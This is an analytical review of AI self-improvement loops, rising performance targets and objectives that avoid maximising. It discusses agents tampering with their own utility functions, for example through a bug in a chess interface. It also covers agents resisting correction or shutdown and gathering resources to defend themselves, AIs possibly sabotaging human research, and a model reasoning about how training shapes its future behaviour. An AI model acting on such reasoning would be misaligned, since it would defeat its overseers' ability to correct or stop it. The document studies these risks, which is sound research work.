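A solver that rewards itself for agreement can also become consistently wrong. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work in which models settled on confident mistakes that they couldn't detect, and the problem grew over repeated rounds. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports an extreme case from the same literature, in which models learned to agree with themselves perfectly by ignoring the question and always giving the same answer. The paper also reviews cases where the score being trained kept rising while other abilities got worse.

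An outside check on the answers removes some of these problems, but the proposer can still exploit its reward by writing tasks that are hard to follow and teach the solver little, such as a program with fifty pointless steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) argues that existing systems level off because their proposers learn to write such artificially complex tasks over long runs. The difficulty target then keeps rising after the solver stops improving.

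To address this, the study has the same model also act as a guide, which scores each new problem on how clean it is and whether it helps with particular theorems that the solver can't yet prove. Software checks the proofs. In fewer than 80 rounds, the system passed the level at which the best standard training method would have stopped improving. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four tries at each.

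Chae and colleagues suggest a limit on self-improvement that better problems might not remove. They gave models many attempts at each question and counted a success if any attempt was right. Training with Absolute Zero helped when attempts were few, but with many attempts the original model did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. They conclude that the training makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, but can't produce solutions the original model would never have tried. However, a language model gives almost any text some small probability, so the limit depends on how many attempts people can make. Chae and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

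Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, attribute these plateaus to a common cause. The loop produces more data each round, but the amount the solver can learn from the data doesn't grow. They suggest having weaker and stronger roles improve each other in turn, increasing the model's size and computing budget as the tasks get richer, and bringing in outside information and tasks. If they are right, a system that keeps improving may also need ever more computing power. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds that once there is nothing left to learn, further training mostly teaches the model to imitate itself.

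### When a benchmark sets the standard

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrite their own code, changing the tools and procedures around a language model that stays the same. In each iteration, the software picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The software tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

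A version doesn't have to beat the record to become a parent of later agents. The software favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be chosen. This helped on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the line went on to produce a version better than all its predecessors.

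Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it, so part of its apparent gain was luck or a better fit to those tasks. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used in the search and may be somewhat too high.

The improvements still helped when Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the best SWE-bench agent. The model solved 59.5% of the tasks there, compared with 19% inside the original agent. Gains tapered off quickly in a comparison run where the original agent did all the rewriting, so agents that had become better at coding seem to have become better at improving themselves too. In the earlier calculations, this is one way to keep *h*, the fraction of the gap that an agent closes,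 from shrinking.

The benchmark's tasks didn't get harder, and no score can exceed 100%. One standard rose with the agents' ability. The software tested an agent on 200 SWE-bench tasks instead of 60 only if the agent solved more than 40% and ranked among the top two in the archive. But this standard affected only how thoroughly the software tested an agent. A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have brought further gains.

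Later systems changed how agents improve, but the software tasks still determine what counts as success. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version of an agent by its whole line of descendants, so a weak version can rank above a stronger one if its descendants perform better. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, rewrites its tools while working on a software problem.

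### Does improvement get costlier?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) asked in *SAHOO* whether repeated self-improvement pulls a model away from its intended goals. They had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. Each revision started with a prompt based on an evaluation of the last answer. The evaluation also used reference solutions, so the feedback didn't depend on the model's judgement alone. The model apparently wasn't retrained, so the experiment is closer to redrafting than to building a better model.

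Average quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. To measure the cost, the study calculates:

ratio = (current quality − first quality) ÷ drift from the first answer

Drift combines changes in meaning, wording, format and the spread of answers. The ratio of quality gains to drift started near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle and then stayed there. Drift per unit of improvement therefore rose early and then stopped rising. Since drift also settled after three to five cycles, the steady ratio implies that quality was levelling off too.

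A model that corrects a mistake also moves away from its first answer, so calling this drift an "alignment cost" is misleading. The 170 violations of explicit rules are better evidence of a problem. All occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Sahoo and colleagues report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged within the limit and in another that 91.5% did. They count 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each task, although the software was supposed to stop a task once it had converged. For truthfulness, the average gain divided by the average drift is about 0.07, but they report a ratio of 0.60. Averaging the ratio task by task could change the result somewhat, but a difference this large suggests that they calculated something else. The study also had no comparison group without safeguards. It is therefore weak evidence that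 later cycles put a model's goals at greater risk.

### Are the returns shrinking?

The table shows what grew in the four systems with the most detailed results.

| System | Length | Task difficulty | Measured ability | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | More than 200 steps | Rose | Smallest model levelled off, larger ones still rising | Same number of tasks, longer answers |
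| R-Zero | 4 rounds | Rose unevenly | Peaked after one to three rounds | About the same |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 iterations | Fixed | Rose overall | One new agent, tested on at most 200 tasks |
| SAHOO | Up to 20 cycles | Fixed | Rose, probably levelling off | One revision per task |

Returns within such loops usually shrink. R-Zero's largest model made 84% of its total gain in the first of its three good rounds. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which self-training reliably helped but levelled off once the model had used enough computing power, and still did worse than training with correct answers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", which is too strong as a general rule because the proof-writing system made progress over 200 rounds. Most of these experiments also used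 small models with little new information from outside, whereas a company developing AI can add data, computing power and better methods.

To assess that wider process, we need to know how good models are at AI research. The benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) uses eight open-ended research tasks to test how well they choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. At least two of 24 experts tried each task, and the benchmark compares each model with the best expert attempt. A model that matches the expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments counts as twice as efficient.

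This efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and about every three months after that (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). At the newer rate, it would grow about tenfold in ten months. The models' final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, did not accelerate in this way. These scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, a rise of about 60% in ten months.

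Both trends can hold if the last points on a task are hard to get. Suppose a model's score after *c* units of computing is 100 − 100 ÷ *c*. It reaches 90 after ten units and 95 after twenty. A model that is twice as efficient reaches 90 after five units, but its score after twenty is 97.5, which is less than 3% higher.

*TasteVal* is strong evidence against a general plateau in models' ability to run research. It doesn't directly measure the returns to self-improvement, because it can't show how much earlier models contributed to each new model's progress. Research may also get harder. If the number of experiments needed for each advance doubled every three months, doubling efficiency in the same period would only keep the pace constant.

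The tasks also came with a research problem already chosen. Models look weaker at judging what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities, in both the ideas they stated and the papers they cited. But this kind of benchmark rewards models for predicting what people will do, so an original idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

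The evidence fits diminishing returns within a closed self-improvement loop better than diminishing returns to AI research as a whole. People still choose many of the problems in AI research and supply the resources, so its progress can't be credited to self-improvement alone.

### Who raises the standard?

In the systems that write their own tasks, the rising standard comes from the training loop. People wrote the rule that rewards harder tasks, decided how many rounds to run and could have stopped the loop at any point. Once R-Zero's training ends, its proposer writes questions when asked, its solver answers them, and neither starts another round. In SAHOO, the model revises an answer because the software sends it another prompt.

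None of these studies reports a deployed model that raised its own standards unprompted. Live-SWE-Agent comes closest because it improves its tools without a separate training run, but improving tools is different from raising a target. Zhao and colleagues report that one model occasionally produced worrying reasoning during training, which they call an "uh-oh moment". They present it as a reason for more safety work, but it isn't evidence of a target that rises after success.

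The lack of evidence for escalation is only mildly reassuring, because these experiments weren't designed to look for it. A direct test could give a model the same kind of job many times with a fixed pass mark. Researchers would record whether it started to set itself higher targets after passing, or to spend more time and computing power than the job required.

People can easily stop the escalation as long as the agent doesn't control the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own code, but not the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. They also ran in an isolated environment with time limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might let the system modify the search process too, and that its tasks might change along with its agents.

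## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its rising standards?

An agent that can rewrite itself has reason to keep its rising standards if it values the rule that raises them. If it values only its current target, it gains nothing by passing on a higher one and may want to stop the target from rising. The self-improving systems in the previous section never faced this choice, because people controlled the criteria for success.

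The difficulty arises when the agent judges a change to itself by its current target. Suppose the target is 100 and the agent is designing a successor, which may be a new program or its own code after a rewrite. A successor that aims for 120 will work for twenty extra points that earn no credit under the current target. So although the update rule has raised the agent's target many times before, the agent sees no benefit in letting that continue.

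### Four possible successors

Suppose an agent has just scored 100 and met its target of 100. Its rule sets each new target five points above the last score, so the next target would be 105. The agent can now rewrite itself, and its successor will run for five rounds and could score up to 125. The agent can freeze the successor's target, lower it to 50, make the successor a maximiser with no target, or give it the same rule. A successor with a target does just enough to meet it.

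| Successor | Scores | Rounds that meet today's target | Rounds that meet the rule's targets | Rounds that meet the successor's own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target of 100 | 100 every round | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lowered target of 50 | 50 every round | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Maximiser | 125 every round | 5 | 1 | – |
| Same rule | 105, 110, 115, 120, 125 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the agent judges its successors by today's target, three are equally good and only the one with the lowered target is bad. If it judges them by the rule, the successor that keeps the rule is clearly best. The maximiser meets the rule's targets only once, because it makes all the improvement it can in the first round and the rule then sets the target at 130. If the agent judges each successor by that successor's own target, lowering the target to 50 looks as good as keeping the rule.

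### Freezing the target

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would try to preserve their goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next utility function, which scores what happens. The agent can make any change to itself at any time.

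They prove that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees how each change will affect its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current utility function. Such an agent might rewrite its code to run faster, but it wouldn't adopt a goal that led to worse results as judged by its current goal. The theorem doesn't hold for an agent that lacks this foresight. If an agent expects to act as before whatever it rewrites, it would see no difference between the four successors and might accidentally pick the one with the lowered target.

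The theorem alone doesn't determine what the agent does in a tie. Bill Hibbard's agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) changes itself only if the change brings a strict gain, so in the example it would leave itself alone. If the update rule is already part of its code, the target will keep rising unless freezing it would bring a strict gain.

Risk can give an agent a reason to stop its standards from rising. Suppose a safe plan always scores 100, while a gamble scores 110 with a probability of 70% and 80 otherwise. A successor with a target of 100 takes the safe plan, but one with a target of 105 must gamble, because the safe plan is certain to fall short. Judged by the agent's current target of 100, raising the standard cuts the chance of success from 100% to 70%, so an agent that foresaw this would switch the rule off. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an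 agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The same agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its goals.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Their reason is that dropping a goal is not in itself a failure to pursue any goal the agent still has. They don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

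In an online discussion of the paper, a critic imagines Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't press it, she no longer has the goal on the second day, so it isn't irrational for her to leave the wall unfinished. The critic argues that she made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall but decided not to press the button. One of the philosophers replies that failing to finish the wall doesn't matter in a future where she no longer has the goal.

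The critic seems right about goals that concern the future. On the first day, Marian wants the wall to end up blue, and she knows that it won't unless she presses the button. But if an agent aims only to score 100 on the present run, that target gives it no reason to freeze, raise or lower its successor's target.

### Lowering the target

An agent has a reason to make success easy if it judges each future round by whatever target it will have then. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic. In their model, each step is worth between 0 and 1. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, as in the earlier examples, an agent can expect a total of at most 10. A hedonistic agent gets all 10 by rewriting its utility function to return 1 whatever happens.

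Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function by submitting a command, and it uses the bug to make every position worth as much as a win. An agent with a moving target could do the same by setting the target to zero. It would be tampering with its own reward by changing the standard it compares its scores with, without falsifying the scores themselves.

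An agent that judges the future by its present values would not do this, provided that it foresees the effect on its behaviour. If the chess agent still cared about winning, it would leave its utility function alone, because it would expect its later self to stop trying to win. Likewise, the successor in the table with a target of 50 never meets today's target.

An agent guided by its present values might still lower its target. If it values performance and treats the target only as a means to it, a lower target may work better. One of the simulated food-seeking agents described earlier did better after its designers lowered its aspiration. An agent that understood this about itself could lower its own target without giving up anything it valued.

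A lower target also doesn't guarantee a harmless agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that has made success trivial might care only about surviving to keep succeeding. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old standard, and perhaps to gather resources to defend itself. A milder outcome they consider possible is that the agent doesn't care whether people shut it down.

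### Becoming a maximiser

In the example, an agent that values today's target has no objection to becoming a maximiser. In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may gain by doing so. His satisficer is content once its expected utility, the average over possible outcomes, reaches a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. The argument rests on a comparison:

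expected utility with a maximiser at work ≥ expected utility with a satisficer at work

This holds because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. A satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out whatever plan it has. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the expected utility the satisficer requires. Armstrong mentions one exception, where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.

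A reader called BruceyB described a case in which an agent can meet its standard only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who requires an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore meets her standard only if she becomes a maximiser before the toss.

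Other readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already expects enough. Armstrong agreed that it might not change, but pointed out that it has no reason to refuse either, since both choices satisfy it. Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties. Sally's problem also disappears if she can commit to a whole strategy before the toss, because she can then plan to refuse the nine. She then behaves like a maximiser without needing to rewrite herself.

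A more effective reply is to change what the agent values. If Sally counts anything above nine paperclips as nine, she expects 8.5 whether or not she becomes a maximiser. With this cap, she would also not be content with a 1-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer would accept because the average is ten. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility is just a maximiser with a limit. He and his critic agreed that the rest of their disagreement was about words.

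The cap matters in practice, though, because it makes extra performance worth less and less. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10, and the agent only wants to reach 100. A successor that averages 100 succeeds half the time, and one that averages 125 succeeds about 99% of the time. Another 25 points would add less than one percentage point. The agent still has a reason to build in a safety margin, but far less reason to keep improving than an agent that values every point. A satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximiser, which might keep working after the satisficer's target was reached.

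Rising targets both strengthen and weaken Armstrong's argument. An agent with a stretch target always falls short of it, so it can rarely object that it already has enough. But if the agent values the rule that raises its targets, a maximiser is a poor successor, because it makes in one round the improvements that the rule would have spread over five.

### Keeping the rule

The argument that agents preserve their goals also supports keeping a rising standard, if the rule itself is the goal. The utility functions in Everitt and colleagues' model score whole histories of actions and observations, not just the latest result. An agent can therefore have this utility function:

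utility of a round = 1 if the score is at least five points above the previous score, and 0 otherwise

The function never changes, even though the target it sets rises from 105 in one round to 125 four rounds later. A foresighted agent that values the function has the same reason to protect it as another agent has to protect a fixed target of 100. By this measure, freezing the target would change the agent's goal.

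So whether the standard keeps rising depends on how it is built into the agent. If a separate piece of code edits the agent's goal after each success, an agent that can reach that code may have an incentive to disable it. If the goal itself refers to past performance, there is no such code to disable. Designers might not notice the difference while the agent can't rewrite itself, because in both cases it would aim for 105, then 110, and so on. To find out which kind of agent they have, they could offer it a choice between successors like those in the table.

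An agent can value the rule without valuing improvement. Suppose the agent can never score more than 125 and has thirty rounds. If it climbs to 125 and stays there, it meets its target five times. If it instead lets its score fall to zero in the sixth round and then climbs by five points a round, it meets its target 29 times. It has followed the rule while making its targets easier to meet, which is a more extreme form of the ratchet effect. A rule based on the best score so far would prevent this, since a bad round doesn't lower a record. Everitt and colleagues note a similar limit to their theorem, which shows that an agent won't change its utility function but doesn't rule out the agent changing the information fed into that function.

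### Could the agent trust a stronger successor?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent can choose exactly what its successor will value. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system often couldn't do this, and that this gives it a reason not to improve itself. A more capable system with different goals threatens the AI that builds it, just as a more capable AI threatens people.

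Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't solve the problem, because a system may learn to value something that only coincided with reward during training. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which took a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, though half were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same objective, comes to value casting it. The successor would then be the first AI's rival for resources.

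An agent that trains a successor may fail to pass on its rising standards. A successor trained to beat its own record might instead learn to value whatever went along with new records in training, such as longer answers or harder-looking tasks. The original agent would then have used its rule for updating targets to train the successor, but the successor would not have adopted that rule as a goal.

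Salib adds that an agent's goal may refer to the agent itself. If it values only the points it scores itself, a separate successor's points are worth nothing to it, and even an exact copy becomes a competitor. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for its own results. For such an agent, every number in the table would be zero unless it regarded the successor as its later self.

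Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a stronger successor might not share its goals, and making sure that the successor does share them. In three of the six possible orders, the AI learns to control its successor's goals before it recognises the danger, so it never has a reason to pause. In the other three it recognises the danger first and pauses, though in one of these it has already improved itself for a while. Salib expects AI systems to recognise the danger first, since most people can follow the argument, then to become able to improve themselves, and only later to learn how to control a successor's goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

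One weakness in the argument is that some improvements, such as faster hardware, better tools or more information about the world, carry little risk to an agent's goals. Salib replies that even a large increase in speed could change what a system values, and that new hardware takes time to build and gives people a chance to notice. That may be true of drastic changes, but an agent could make many small ones, check the results as it went, and improve a good deal before it had to take a serious risk.

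An AI also has less reason to hold back from improving itself if people or rival systems will build a stronger AI anyway. Salib suggests that AI systems could coordinate better than people do, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. They might even sabotage human research to prevent a stronger system from appearing, so an AI that declined to improve itself because it feared such a system would hardly be safe.

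There is little evidence so far of the predicted plateau. In the research benchmark described in the previous section, models' efficiency at choosing experiments was still doubling every few months. But people decide whether to build the next model, so this result doesn't show what AI systems would do if they made that decision themselves.

An agent's standard affects how willing it is to risk building a successor that might not share its goals. Suppose the agent can't score more than 100 without building a stronger successor, which has a 40% chance of sharing its goals. Assume that a successor with different goals achieves nothing the agent values. The table shows the chance of success in the next round.

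| What the agent values | Chance of success if it stays as it is | Chance of success with a stronger successor |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed target of 100 | 100% | 40% |
| Beating its last score of 100 by five points | 0% | 40% |

The agent with the fixed target has every reason to stay as it is, but the one that values the rule that raises its target is certain to fail unless it takes the risk of building a successor. It could avoid that risk by letting its score fall and then raising it again, but it would have to give up some rounds first. A maximiser compares the sizes of the results, so with the same odds it would build the successor only if the successor scored more than two and a half times as much. Salib's argument therefore applies best to agents with fixed, reachable targets and least well to agents whose targets rise steadily.

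### A model that considers its own training

No experiment has yet offered a model the choice in these examples, but there is some evidence that models think about how training will change them. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported on a language model that the organisation had put through its standard behavioural tests (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It also sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when deciding what to do.

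Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habit, formed in reinforcement learning, of thinking about how to earn reward and about the test itself. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions further evidence that models sometimes take later versions into account, and in some cases describe them as future versions of themselves.

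A model that reasons this way has the foresight that the theorem on goal preservation requires. It could behave well in training so that training doesn't change goals its developers didn't intend. In the examples that Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers shared the goals it was protecting.

The observation is very weak evidence about targets. The model was considering which behaviour training would reinforce, not what level of performance should count as success. Wanting a later version to behave well is compatible with a fixed standard, a rising one or none at all. The model also couldn't choose how training would change it, and could only guess what its developers would do with its answers. A model that reasons this way might be able to protect a rising standard if it had one, but nothing in these reports suggests that GLM-5.3 has one.

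## Which objectives let an agent pursue a target without ratcheting it upward?

Several kinds of objective keep a target fixed as an agent improves, but most don't limit the resources the agent uses to reach it. To compare them, suppose the agent's capability doubles.

| Objective | Target | Effort and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed threshold | Stays the same | Can grow without limit if the agent maximises its chance of success |
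| Make the average result equal a set value | Stays the same | Depend on a separate rule against extreme plans |
| Explore only while below a target | Stays the same | Exploration ends sooner |
| Choose at random from the better part of a trusted distribution | Still the better part of the same distribution | Stay close to what the distribution contains |
| Keep a quantity near a set point | Stays the same | Usually fall, unless the agent seeks perfect control |

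Some targets have to move, and then people need a rule that limits the movement. Every such rule costs some performance.

### A fixed threshold and the search for certainty

Suppose an agent must deliver 100 parcels today. The target doesn't rise as the agent improves, and delivering a 101st parcel adds nothing. But an agent that maximises its chance of success can still gain from more effort. Say it would fail 10% of the time without extra effort, and each unit of effort on checks and spare vans halves that rate. Ten units cut the failure rate to about one in 10,000, and twenty units to about one in ten million. Another unit always helps a little, so an agent whose objective doesn't penalise effort never has a reason to stop.

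This can get worse as the agent becomes more capable, because it gains new ways to remove small risks. People are one of those risks, since they might switch the agent off or need its vans for something else. The agent could therefore come into conflict with people even over a goal as modest as delivering 100 parcels.

Subtracting effort from the agent's score gives it a stopping point. If each unit of effort subtracts a thousandth of the value of a success, the agent stops after six units, with a failure rate of about 0.16%. If its capability doubles, so that one unit does the work of two, it stops after four. However, the designer has to count every kind of resource, because the agent has no reason to limit its use of any that are left out.

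The designer could instead ask the agent for a 99% chance of success, which takes four units in the first case. Like Armstrong's satisficers, the agent might still do far more than that, so it also needs a rule for when to stop.

### Aiming for an average

SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that don't maximise. Their goals are ranges, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a set value. Requiring an expected total of exactly 6 rules out maximising, which a requirement of at least 6 would still allow.

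The agent meets such a target by mixing two actions:

chance of the higher action = (target − lower value) ÷ (higher value − lower value)

With a target of 6 and actions worth 4 and 10, it takes the second action one time in three.

Most tasks have several steps, so the agent has to carry its target from one step to the next. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach. After acting, it sets its new target at the same relative position in the range it can now reach. In an example from SatisfIA, an agent takes a bus to the market to buy apples. The bus has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time. If it does, the agent can buy three apples or six, so the trip yields between two and four apples on average.

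Suppose the target is three, halfway along that range. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is halfway between three and six, or 4.5, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two purchases. If the bus is late, the new target is zero. The probability-weighted average of the two new targets is still three. Good luck raises the target for the rest of this trip, but it doesn't raise the overall goal, as it would with a record target.

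SatisfIA proves that this procedure meets the target on average whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can achieve from the start. The proof assumes the agent's model of the world is correct, and it doesn't guarantee the total in any single run. For example, if an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and its target is one apple in total, it may toss a coin each day. It then ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter.

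An agent can also meet a target average through extreme behaviour. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that restores the Earth's average temperature by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A more capable agent has more such mixtures available. If its options run from 0 to 10, it can average 6 by choosing 10 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. If its options extend to 20, it can also average 6 by choosing 20 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest, so the same target allows more drastic runs.

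SatisfIA aims to prevent this by using the freedom that such goals leave. Usually only one plan, or a few equivalent ones, maximises a total, but many plans average 6, so the agent can choose among them by safety. An interval, such as 5 to 7, leaves even more plans to choose from. If the interval extends to the highest possible total, the agent becomes a kind of satisficer.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might have to bring home ten apples or oranges, in any mix, for at most one euro each. The agent first picks an action freely, using whatever safety criteria its designers prefer. It then picks other actions that could bring the average back into the acceptable range, and gives the first action the highest probability that keeps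 the average within that range.

Simple safety criteria can backfire. In another of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can pick or eat at most six a day. One criterion favours keeping the remaining target near the middle of what is still possible, which makes the agent pick six apples on each of the first two days. A second criterion discourages large changes on any one day, so the agent does nothing for four days and then has to pick two, six and six on the last three. When the two criteria are added together, the agent still picks six apples on the first day. SatisfIA attributes these failures to evaluating the criteria only one step ahead.

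A longer-term criterion, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. An agent with more money, hardware or access could usually cause more disorder, so this criterion should discourage it from acquiring resources it doesn't need. Dima and colleagues also suggest staying close to a default way of acting learned from people. Since any such measure may be wrong too, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, rather than strictly minimise the measure.

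The theory is still far from practical systems. Dima and colleagues' guarantee applies to worlds with a finite number of states, none of which can recur, and the agent must know how likely each action is to lead to each state. They mention promising early results with learned estimates, but only for a single quantity. SatisfIA also requires designers to write the decision rule by hand, which excludes an agent that consists of one large neural network. Its researchers acknowledge that their agent might cause other systems to maximise, but they don't address that problem. In spring 2024 the project had no clear conclusions.

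These agents also don't set their next targets, so whether the targets ratchet depends on the people who set them. A household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve could set each week's target at 26 minus the apples it has left. A good week would then lower the next target, whereas it would raise a stretch target.

### Exploring only below the target

A learning agent can use a target to decide when to stop experimenting. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions, each of which pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The agent takes the action with the highest value by this formula:

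value = times tried × (average reward − target)

Suppose the agent has tried one action seven times with an average reward of 0.4, and another twice with an average of 0.6. With a target of 0.7, their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent takes the less familiar action, which may prove good enough. With a target of 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.6. Both actions seem good enough, and the agent keeps to the familiar one even though the other has a higher average.

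On average, each try changes an action's value by its true probability of success minus the target. The value of an action below the target therefore keeps dropping until the agent abandons it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually takes only actions above the target, if any exist.

Raising this agent's target beyond its ability makes it perform worse, because it never settles on an action. Suppose the target is 0.9 and the agent has two actions, which succeed 40% and 60% of the time. Their values fall by 0.5 and 0.3 per try on average. The agent keeps switching between them, which keeps the two values about level, so it spends three tries in eight on the worse action and averages 0.525. With a target of 0.5, it would have settled on the better action and averaged 0.6.

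Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also studied the agent's *regret*, the reward it can expect to lose by not taking the best action from the start. Regret normally grows without limit, though slowly, even for good learning methods. Using approximations, they derived a finite limit on this agent's regret when the target lies halfway between the success rates of the best and second-best actions. In simulations with 100 actions, the agent found the best one faster than three other methods did.

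However, an agent rarely knows where that halfway point is, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi themselves call using it a type of "cheating". If the agent sets a lower target, it may settle on an inferior action and lose the same amount in every later round.

People can also use such an agent to maximise. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest giving a series of agents higher and higher targets. If one agent succeeds and the next fails, the best possible result lies between their targets. Someone who raises a single agent's target after each success is running the same search.

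The version for neural networks, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, computes a local target for each situation:

local target = *β* × overall target + (1 − *β*) × best result expected there

Here *β* is the shortfall in recent results as a share of the overall target, and it is zero once the agent has reached that target. In one task, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, with an overall target of 195. If recent runs average 156 steps, *β* is 0.2, and in a situation where the agent expects 160 steps at best, its local target is 167.

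The agent learned this task faster than the standard methods in the comparison. In a second task, it had to find a reward at the end of a branching path. After about 100,000 runs, its average return had reached 0.8 out of 1 and it explored much less. A program with a standard exploration bonus took about 200,000 runs to reach the same return, and still didn't narrow its search.

The target limited only the agent's exploration. The underlying learning method still maximised returns, so the agent kept taking the best action it knew. A target of 195 out of 200 is also too close to the maximum to show whether such an agent would settle for much less than it could achieve.

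Telling a language model to stop may work less well than building a stopping rule into its code. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models chose settings for physics simulations and were told explicitly that every attempt added to the total computation. Experts who read the logs found that models sometimes had a good enough result early but kept looking for the optimal one. Other times, models stopped at the first result that seemed to work and missed one that needed less computation.

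### Choosing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

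Dropping the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining one at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, as long as harm is never negative. Suppose one action in a thousand is disastrous but looks best to the agent because the agent's utility function leaves out the harm. A maximiser always takes it. A quantilizer takes it 1% of the time if *q* is 0.1 and 10% of the time if *q* is 0.01.

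The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility of any method that never makes an action more than a set number of times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution.

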